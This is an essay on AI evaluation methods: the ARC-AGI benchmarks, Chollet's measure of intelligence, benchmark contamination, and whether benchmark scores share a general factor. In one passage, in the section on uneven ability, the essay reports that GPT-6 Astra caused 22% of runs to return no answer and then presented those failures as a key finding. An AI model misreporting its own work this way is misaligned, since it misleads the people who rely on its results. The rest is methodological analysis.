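The figures from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last two come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1% for the leading system in July 2026, which differs from 15.8% by less than one project. Some of the rise up to Fable 5 may have come from the Center for AI Safety upgrading the software around the models, so the index measures a model together with its tools.

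A rate of 41.3% is closer to human performance than it looks, because a human freelancer would not score 100% either. If a second, equally skilled professional redid every project and the evaluators always preferred one version, the second professional would win only half the time. Ties count as successes, so the real human figure would be higher than 50%, but 41.3% still does not mean two fifths of the way to human quality.

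The index still leaves out a great deal of work, such as nursing, plumbing and cooking, because it covers only jobs that a person can do remotely. It scores finished products, so it doesn't measure how well an agent would win a client's trust or get to know a company over three years. Every project counts equally, whatever its price, and a nearly perfect result counts the same as a useless one. The success rate also leaves out the work of checking, since a client whose agent succeeds on 99 of 240 projects still has to find the 141 failures.

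### Why a missing ability matters more for AI

The objection that tests omit important abilities applies more strongly to AI evaluation than to IQ tests, because a person's scores on the tested abilities predict the untested ones much better than an AI system's scores do. In McGrew's analysis, learning efficiency loads .83 on g. If scores follow the bell curve, only about one in 700 people whose g is two standard deviations above average will be below average at learning efficiency. GPT-5, by contrast, had full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Until researchers know how abilities correlate in AI systems, they have to test each ability that matters.

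Adding tests of creativity and emotional intelligence, as critics of IQ tests propose, helps less with AI. Models already score well on these tests, and the scores have been poor predictors of whether a model produces varied ideas or converses well. Evaluators learn more by watching a system do the task they care about. GPT-5.5 led AI IQ in May 2026 but matched professionals on only 6.3% of the freelance projects, and GPT-6 Astra, which solved every Mensa puzzle, matched them on about 21%.

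Tests of whole tasks show that a system failed, but not why. An agent may fail an architecture project because it misread a drawing, lost track of the brief or had poor taste, and the automation rate is the same in each case. Developers need tests of separate abilities to find the cause.

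## Do AI tests reward stored knowledge over learning?

Critics of IQ tests say they reward what people already know. This criticism applies more strongly to AI benchmarks, because a language model is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and that text may include the test questions.

### Buying skill

The AI researcher François Chollet made the fullest case for this complaint in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), starting with chess. In the 1970s many researchers believed that playing chess well required the whole range of rational thought. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, researchers realised that they had learned how to build a chess machine but very little about human thinking. What they had built was useful only for similar board games.

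Chess skill is good evidence of intelligence in a person because nobody is born knowing the game. A strong player must have learned it, using abilities that could also have been used to learn many other things. But a machine's engineers can write their own knowledge of the game into the program, or supply so much practice that hardly any situation is new. Chollet's extreme example is a lookup table that stores situations with the right response to each and handles a new one by finding the nearest match. With unlimited practice data, such a table could master any video game but would still be useless at everything else.

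One example is OpenAI Five, a system built to play the team video game Dota 2, which practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found, within days, reliable ways to win. It could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising from that experience. For a single task, his formula reduces roughly to

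efficiency = skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

He measures the last three as shares of the information in a complete solution. Prior knowledge is the share the system starts with, experience is the share it takes in through practice, and generalisation difficulty is the share missing from the simplest solution to the practice examples.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Both start with 0.1 of the solution, but the first takes in 0.3 from practice and the second takes in 0.9. Their skill is equal, so we can leave it out and calculate efficiency by dividing the difficulty by the sum of what each system started with and what it took in. The first gets 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 and the second gets 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5, so the first is two and a half times as efficient. If the practice examples cover every situation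 in the test, the difficulty is zero, so the efficiency is also zero, however well the system plays.

Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, since no general method exists for finding the shortest program that solves a task. In practice, Chollet recommends comparing systems that have similar prior knowledge and can reach the same level of skill, to see which needs less experience. He doesn't claim that his definition is the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in learning, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of it. That seems right, since a doctor who learned slowly and now diagnoses superbly is intelligent in the everyday sense, but would score lower under the formula because of the years of study.

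### Where the parallel with Cattell fails

Chollet links his distinction between skill and the ability to acquire it to Cattell's distinction between crystallised and fluid ability. The match is loose because Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency includes memory and learning strategies as well as reasoning. It therefore covers at least two broad abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, fluid reasoning and learning efficiency.

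The larger difference between people and AI systems is in how much their experience varies. Among people with similar schooling, vocabulary is fair evidence of how well they learn, because the denominator of Chollet's formula is similar for all of them. AI systems can differ enormously in the data they learned from, and companies rarely publish the details. A system that answers more questions than its rival may have learned better or just practised more.

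### Three versions of a puzzle test

With the paper, Chollet published the benchmark now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids. In one puzzle, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. The test-taker then gets a new "before" grid and has to produce the "after" grid, with the right size and every cell correct.

The puzzles resemble Raven's matrices, but people wrote most of them by hand, each has its own rule, and some are kept secret for official scoring. They require only prior knowledge that Chollet considers close to innate, such as that objects hold together, that agents pursue goals, and how to count to about ten.

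He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which has released two harder versions. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes all three.

| | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | find the rule behind a few pairs of grids | the same, with several rules applied in sequence | play a game without being told the rules or the goal |
| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | a few minutes a game, at most about 20 |
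| Early AI result | 20% (2020 competition) | 24% (2025 competition) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Best result in November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

In ARC-AGI-3 the test-taker sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, and sees what changes. Each game has several levels, and the later ones build on what the player worked out earlier. The score depends on the number of actions:

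level score = (actions a person needed / actions the AI needed)²

A system that takes 20 actions where a person took 10 scores 25% on that level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count more, so in a five-level game, finishing the first four at a human pace earns 67%, while finishing only the first at that pace earns 7%. Models that scored 0.5% or less when the test launched had therefore barely started the games.

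### Scores and costs for people and machines

The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 means that, for each game, at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level, not that a typical person scores 100%. On ARC-AGI-1, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites an independent study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 76% on one public set of puzzles and 64% on another.

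On ARC Prize's results page, ten entries from three companies score exactly 98.5% on the first version of the test, so the few puzzles they miss may be faulty or ambiguous. Progress on the third version took eight months, but the scores depend heavily on how much of its earlier thinking a model can use. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies, while in the other, the company's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

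| System | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Most of the standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Even with its reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% when OpenAI's software managed its history, 34 points more than its best result of 62.7% in the standard set-up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that people were comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol got in the standard set-up. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a large gain.

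GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. Its run in the standard set-up cost about $475 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted and $5 more for each one they completed, so a person cost roughly a twentieth as much as the 99.9% run. On ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize puts the cost of the 2025 competition winner, a small system that got only 24% right, at $0.20 per puzzle.

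GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human figure is the median among players who completed the level, which leaves out everyone who got stuck, so the comparison favors people.

### How a test of novelty becomes a test of practice

A test is contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. A developer can search that data for the questions, but a search for exact wording misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders usually can't see the data, but they can ask a model to complete a question from its first half, or use questions written after its training data ended.

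Another method is to compare scores on old and new questions. Suppose a model gets 90% of 500 published questions right and 78% of 500 new ones in the same style. Luck would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points, but the new questions may be harder. To check, testers can give both sets to a model trained before the old questions appeared. If that model scores 10 points lower on the new questions, contamination explains only about 2 points of the first model's 12-point gap.

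Sometimes a model's reasoning shows that it is already familiar with a benchmark. ARC-AGI files store colours as digits, and the foundation's prompt shows models only the digits, with no mention of the benchmark or the colour code. But in the foundation's tests, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which matches the code. A random guess would get both colours right about once in 90 tries. This is strong evidence that the model had learned from ARC-AGI material, but it isn't evidence that the secret puzzles leaked, because the public ones have been online since 2019. It also doesn't show how much the familiarity raised the score.

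Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't solve the problem, because a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. Suppose there were 50 kinds of rule and every puzzle combined three of them. There would be 19,600 possible combinations, and each would appear about 50 times in a training set of a million random puzzles. The secret puzzles would then be new examples of combinations the system had already trained on, so generalisation difficulty in Chollet's formula would fall towards zero. People also benefit from practice, gaining about 4 IQ points when they take a test a second time, but they practise on far fewer puzzles.

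*ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation believes this happened with both earlier versions, by accident or on purpose. The foundation's competitions show how much practice on puzzles can help. The best entry in 2020 scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written rules. In 2024 the strongest entries reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a system briefly trains on each puzzle's own examples before answering. The 2025 winner combined this with large numbers of generated puzzles. By December 2026 the winning score on the secret ARC-AGI-2 set was 91.25%. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A model that small can't hold much general knowledge, so its skill probably came mostly from puzzles.

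General models improved over the same period, so the effect of practice is hard to isolate. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that ARC-AGI-1 scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3 then reached 87.5% by reasoning at length, which took a very large amount of computation. ARC Prize says o3 can adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not.

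For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published 25 games and kept 110 hidden, deliberately making the hidden games unlike the public ones. Scores on the public games mean little, since the foundation released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying people's moves, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a self-reported 100%. The foundation also found that software written with some public games in mind raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

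Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra learned the hidden games or had practised on similar ones, because OpenAI could have trained it on thousands of invented games. There is also a small risk that the 55 games used to test companies' models will leak, because the tests run on the companies' own servers. The competition avoids that risk by running entries offline on a separate set of games. The winner scored 72.56%, and although competitors had prepared specially for this kind of game, they hadn't seen those particular ones. So AI systems can work out the rules of unfamiliar games to a considerable degree.

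ARC-AGI-3 does not measure whether they do so efficiently in Chollet's sense, because it counts only the actions a system takes inside the new game. Chollet's formula would also include everything the system did before, as prior knowledge and experience. The count leaves out a person's earlier life too, but the foundation chose testers without regard to puzzle-solving experience, and most of them had presumably never trained for games like these.

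### Finding a rule and keeping to it

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) uses three tests from psychology to study simpler steps in learning. Ten models were given matrix puzzles, a search task and a card-sorting task, each as text and as pictures.

In the search task, the test-taker opens boxes to find a token, which then moves to a box that hasn't held it yet. The score is the share of tokens found multiplied by the share of guesses that weren't avoidable errors, such as reopening a box already found empty. The 11 people who took the test averaged .90, the score for finding all 8 tokens in 40 guesses with 4 avoidable errors. With a written record of their earlier moves, they averaged .98, so remembering was their main difficulty.

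The models always had the record, but several still scored near zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from .63 to .99 when a text description accompanied the picture. The description contained no new information, which suggests that GPT-5 had trouble reading and updating what it saw.

Of the three tasks, card sorting comes closest to a test of learning. The test-taker matches cards by colour, shape or number and has to find out from feedback which rule applies. After five correct answers in a row, the rule changes without warning. The score for each rule is 5 divided by the number of guesses, so someone who needs eight guesses scores .63. People averaged .78, and .84 when they had a record of their moves. More models reached the human range on this task than on the other two. The weaker models working from pictures made most of their errors after finding the right rule, when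 they stopped following it or went back to one that the feedback had ruled out.

Eleven people are too few to set a human standard, and only nine took the text version of the matrix puzzles. They got about 43% right, compared with 81% for people in an earlier study of the picture version, so the text version is an unnatural test for people. The models include GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer systems have overtaken. GPT-6 Astra's perfect Mensa results from pictures suggest that the weakness with images has shrunk. Programs also generated the text puzzles, a method Chollet advises against because a system can learn how the programs make them. The card-sorting task is less open to this problem because knowing how the task works doesn't reveal which rule currently applies.

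### Learning that lasts

All these tests measure learning within one session. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so whatever it learns in a conversation exists only in the text it is currently processing. That knowledge is lost when the conversation ends unless other software saves it.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents whose parameters stay fixed during a game. Each agent tries a few actions to test a guess about the rules, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files it can consult later in the game. Frieder's best entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Test-time training, by contrast, changes the parameters, but only to solve the puzzle at hand.

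Memory within a session has a large effect on performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history.

Lasting learning after deployment gets much less attention. The checklist by Hendrycks and colleagues includes it, and GPT-5 scored zero on that part. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test it, because no game depends on what a player learned in another. Psychologists routinely test children's lasting learning, for example with the invented names for sea creatures in the Kaufman battery.

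An equivalent test for AI could teach a system the invented rules of a fictional company on Monday and question it on Friday, with Monday's text removed. It would also have to check that the system still did its old tasks as well as before, since further training can make a neural network lose skills. One advantage over testing people is that researchers can restore the system to its original state and teach it again as often as necessary, whereas a child can learn the sea creatures for the first time only once.

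### When users want knowledge

Most people who ask an AI system about a tax form or a drug interaction don't care how efficiently it learned the answer. Chollet accepts that measuring skill is appropriate when the task is the goal. Testers also still measure knowledge directly. For example, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of factual accuracy.

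Using broad knowledge well is also an ability. A lookup table can list drug interactions, but someone who describes three symptoms and a list of medicines needs a system that can tell which facts apply. Knowledge can also lead to new results. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. Its training data could not have contained those solutions. Yet the same model scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up, so anyone who judged its intellect by that learning test would have badly underestimated what it could do with its knowledge.

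*ARC-AGI-3* explains the limits of this reply. Reasoning models do well where their training covers the subject and a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics. Human reasoning, according to the paper, is not limited by knowledge of a subject. That goes too far, since schooling improves people's scores even on matrix puzzles, but the difference in degree is probably real. A company whose staff use home-made software with no manual can't rely on a model's stored knowledge, and would learn little from a high score on a test of facts. The ARC-AGI-3 games are closer to its problem, though they have fixed rules and a definite way to win, which most offices lack. The company would learn more by trying the system on its software for a week.

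## Do different AI tests rank systems the same way?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, much as people do on IQ subtests, and several researchers have applied the methods used to derive g to benchmark scores. Two tests can still give opposite impressions of the same model, as open mathematical problems and ARC-AGI-3 did of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A general factor in benchmark scores

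The first such study, by Ryan Burnell and colleagues in 2023, covered only 29 models and found three factors, according to Kearns's (2025) Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. For *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Each model had scores on 12 tests, which they sorted into four abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, including fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge.

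The 12 tests correlated .73 with one another on average, compared with the .29 that Carroll found for people. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, above the 40 to 60% usual for people. The four abilities did not separate cleanly, and the statistical model that fitted had the general factor and one narrower factor for subject knowledge and reading. Ilić and Gignac call the general factor "artificial general ability" because they are unsure whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement.

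Epoch AI found a similar pattern in newer benchmarks. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between models' rankings on any two was .73. It was .79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and .68 for benchmarks of different kinds. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using models that have taken several benchmarks to compare how hard the benchmarks are. If the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second is harder, and a good result on it raises a model's index more.

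Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the data behind the index with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. The largest component captured about half of the variance, and its main weights were all positive. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the largest component captured 90% of the variance across five well-known benchmarks, though only 19 models had scores on all five.

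### Why the factor comes cheaply

Suppose researchers give a vocabulary test and a ball-throwing test to children aged 5 to 15. Among children of the same age, the two skills are unrelated, and scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10. But children gain 7 points a year on both. Ages spread evenly over ten years have a standard deviation of 2.9 years, so age adds a variance of about (7 × 2.9)², or 410, to the 100 found within one age. The correlation in the whole group is

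correlation = variance due to age / (variance due to age + variance within an age) = 410 / 510 = .80

Suppose children of different ages took ten tests of skills that improve with age, such as vocabulary and throwing. A factor analysis would find a strong general factor, even though vocabulary would not predict throwing ability among ten-year-olds. IQ tests avoid this problem by comparing people only with others of the same age.

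Benchmark studies usually pool models of very different sizes and ages. A large recent model beats a small old one at nearly everything, which makes the benchmarks correlate. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark that covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any other test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

Krakauer adds that models are not a random sample. Developers build each one to beat its predecessors, train it on much the same internet text as their rivals use, and tune it to known benchmarks. To allow for progress over time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed how far each model fell above or below it. The largest component's share dropped from 90% to 77%, but a general factor remained. This adjustment does not account for model size, which can differ enormously between models released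 in the same month.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor is breaking up as models specialise, since its share of the variance fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024. This is very weak evidence, because the later group contains only four models, and four models with purely random scores on four benchmarks would give a largest component of about 60%. With the general component removed, the remaining correlations between the five benchmarks averaged −.24, but this doesn't support the argument either. Subtracting an equally weighted total from five scores forces the average to about −.25, whatever the models are like.

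### Taking size out of the scores

Kearns tested the effect of size directly, using 4,395 openly available models that ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The models were scored on 19 multiple-choice subtasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, which include counting objects, detecting sarcasm and following a series of swaps. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks share. The analysis did not include model size, yet size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on this factor.

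Kearns then predicted each subtask score from size alone with an S-shaped curve:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(log size − β)))

Here c is the score from guessing, β is the log of the size at which a model is halfway between guessing and full marks, and α sets how steeply scores rise. On a subtask with five options, a halfway size of 7 billion parameters and α = 1, the curve predicts 27% for a model with 0.7 billion parameters, 60% for one with 7 billion and 93% for one with 70 billion. A 7-billion-parameter model that scores 70% is 10 points above the curve's prediction. When Kearns correlated these differences instead of the raw scores, the average correlation between subtasks fell from .64 to .48.

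Size therefore explains part of the general factor, but most of the correlation remains after accounting for it. The rest could reflect a real general ability or other kinds of scale that a parameter count misses, such as the amount of training data. Kearns also did not remove the many models on the leaderboard that are modified versions of a few originals and inherit their strengths.

Kearns's own model of the scores, the structured capabilities model, lets size influence several abilities, which in turn determine the scores:

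ability = weight × log size + the model's own difference
score = sum of (loading × ability) + error specific to the subtask

It applies the S-shaped curve by transforming the scores first. The table shows how much of the shared variance the three largest factors explain in each version of the analysis.

| Version | Largest factor | Next factor | Third factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factor analysis | 72% | 16% | at most 12% |
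| S-shaped curve, without size | 41% | 37% | 14% |
| S-shaped curve, with size | 41% | 36% | 14% |

Kearns concludes that including size in the analysis shows the general factor is illusory. But in the middle row, the curve had already split the dominant factor before size was included, which counts against that conclusion. The new factors may also reflect how difficult tasks are more than what kinds of ability they require. The largest factor covers easy tasks such as counting and rises early as models get larger, while the third covers tasks that require long chains of tracking and appears mainly in the largest models.

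The structured model may predict new results better than two alternatives. Kearns left out one subtask at a time, estimated abilities from the other 18, and used the weakest 80% of models on the missing subtask to predict the results of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components and 3.56 for size alone. But the improvement over the principal components method was not statistically significant (p = .64), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask. Separating scale from ability is sensible, but the evidence so far that it improves prediction is weak.

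### Why models improve at everything together

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, just as a single cause and Thomson's overlapping processes both predict a general factor in people's test scores.

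A second, smaller component slightly supports the contingent view. It separates models that are good at carrying out tasks on computers from those that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five models at one end were all Claude models, while the five at the other were all from OpenAI. The component was barely larger than random data would produce, but it fits the public impression that Anthropic concentrates on coding agents.

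Rankings also differed by subject in 2026. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Overall, GPT-6 Astra led by 166 to 164, a small gap on a scale where 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166, equal to GPT-6 Astra's overall score.

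### Two leading models, several rankings

Epoch AI has also compared its index with how well models do its own office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Reviewers marked the results against a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

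The models may have met the easier requirements, so a score of 65% does not mean that the work is two thirds done. If a person had submitted the models' work, it would have been rejected or sent back on every task. The researchers removed a chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, so the remaining tasks are harder by design.

In November the scores of the two models' newer versions diverged. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested, including the two at the top of the index, met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on the index.

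The October trial had only 11 tasks, so the choice of tasks could change the results a good deal. If the gap between two models typically varies by 20 points from task to task, the average gap over 11 tasks has a typical error of about 6 points. A 17-point gap is then unlikely to come from the choice of tasks alone, while a 5-point gap easily could.

A different test of professional work gave the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, although they judged it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the strongest AI to be most valuable and left out industries such as government and real estate. The table adds the ARC-AGI-3 results.

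| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's benchmark index | roughly level | roughly level |
| Epoch AI's own work | 82% | 65% |
| GDPx | behind | first |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 81.2% | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, reasoning preserved | 97.7% | 100% |

These results can all be correct, because a research group's reports and a chip designer's problems are different kinds of work, and neither test is meant to cover all jobs.

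The strong correlations across benchmarks are a poor guide to such close contests. If two benchmarks correlate .73 across all models, they agree on which of two randomly chosen models is better about 76% of the time. If the leading models vary only a third as much as models in general, the correlation among them falls to about .34, and the benchmarks agree on only about 61% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This effect, called range restriction, also weakens ability tests among employees.

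### Uneven ability

The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains that AI ability is called "jagged" when a system does very well on some problems and fails on others that seem similar. A person who can design a sound experiment will normally notice when the equipment is switched off. In the October trial, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit on models' answers so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

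The failures have changed as models have improved. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that Fable 5.2 comes close to matching most human experts on intellectual tasks done with a computer, but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He says this unevenness no longer consists of simple errors or invented facts, which makes it harder to describe. It is also harder to test, because a wrong sum is easy to mark, but it takes an experienced designer to see that a chart contains too much information, as one of Fable 5.1's charts did in the October trial.

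### The same model under other conditions

Wording can change a model's score. The Yale Review describes a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, since small kiwis still count. Every model did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may be different now, but a test that uses only one wording per question can't detect it.

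The software around a model can affect its score more than the choice of model does. On ARC-AGI-3, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard set-up but trails it when the software preserves both models' reasoning. The software company MindStudio argues that the second set-up is fair if the products people use also preserve reasoning and rival models get the same help.

Many models also have effort settings that control how long they reason before answering. Epoch AI used each model's best result across its settings for the component analysis. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but someone who pays for a cheaper setting gets a weaker system than the one that earned the score. Taking the best result also favors models with more attempts, just as a child would benefit from taking three IQ tests and keeping the highest score. If three settings were equally good and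 each score had a typical error of 3 points, the best of the three would be about 2.5 points too high on average.

Errors in the tests add to the uncertainty. In October 2026 Epoch AI published reviews of other benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart report that it verified one, judged three flawed, and had too little information to judge four more.

### Norms, reliability and exchangeability

AI testing has no norm sample like the WAIS-5's, because it is unclear which models should count. Ilić and Gignac note that there is no accepted rule for deciding when two models are distinct. They removed duplicates in three ways, leaving 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, and got very similar results each time. That is reassuring about the general factor, but it is still unclear which group a new model should be compared with.

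Reliability is easier to measure in AI than in people, because a tester can run a model a hundred times without it improving from practice. The number of questions still limits precision. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right has a typical error of about 4.6 points from the choice of questions alone. Such errors are simple to calculate, but methodologists whom Kearns cites are still urging benchmark designers to report them. Repeating identical questions doesn't show whether the score would stay about the same if the questions were reworded or the software changed.

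Exchangeability, or whether one test can replace another, is the weakest point. Epoch AI has published the correlations between benchmarks, but a correlation across all models does not show how much one model's results on two tests are likely to differ. Psychologists can estimate this for IQ tests because the scores are on the same scale. Raw benchmark percentages have no common scale, and even the two AI IQ rankings, which share one, differ by 10 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

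Researchers could run a better check with Epoch AI's index by dividing its benchmarks into two halves, calculating each model's index from each half, and recording the gaps. If benchmarks correlate .34 among leading models, two halves of 20 benchmarks each would correlate about .91 and agree on the order of two leading models about 87% of the time. The index may therefore be quite dependable as a summary of benchmarks. But it did not predict the 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on a test of office work, because their index scores were level.
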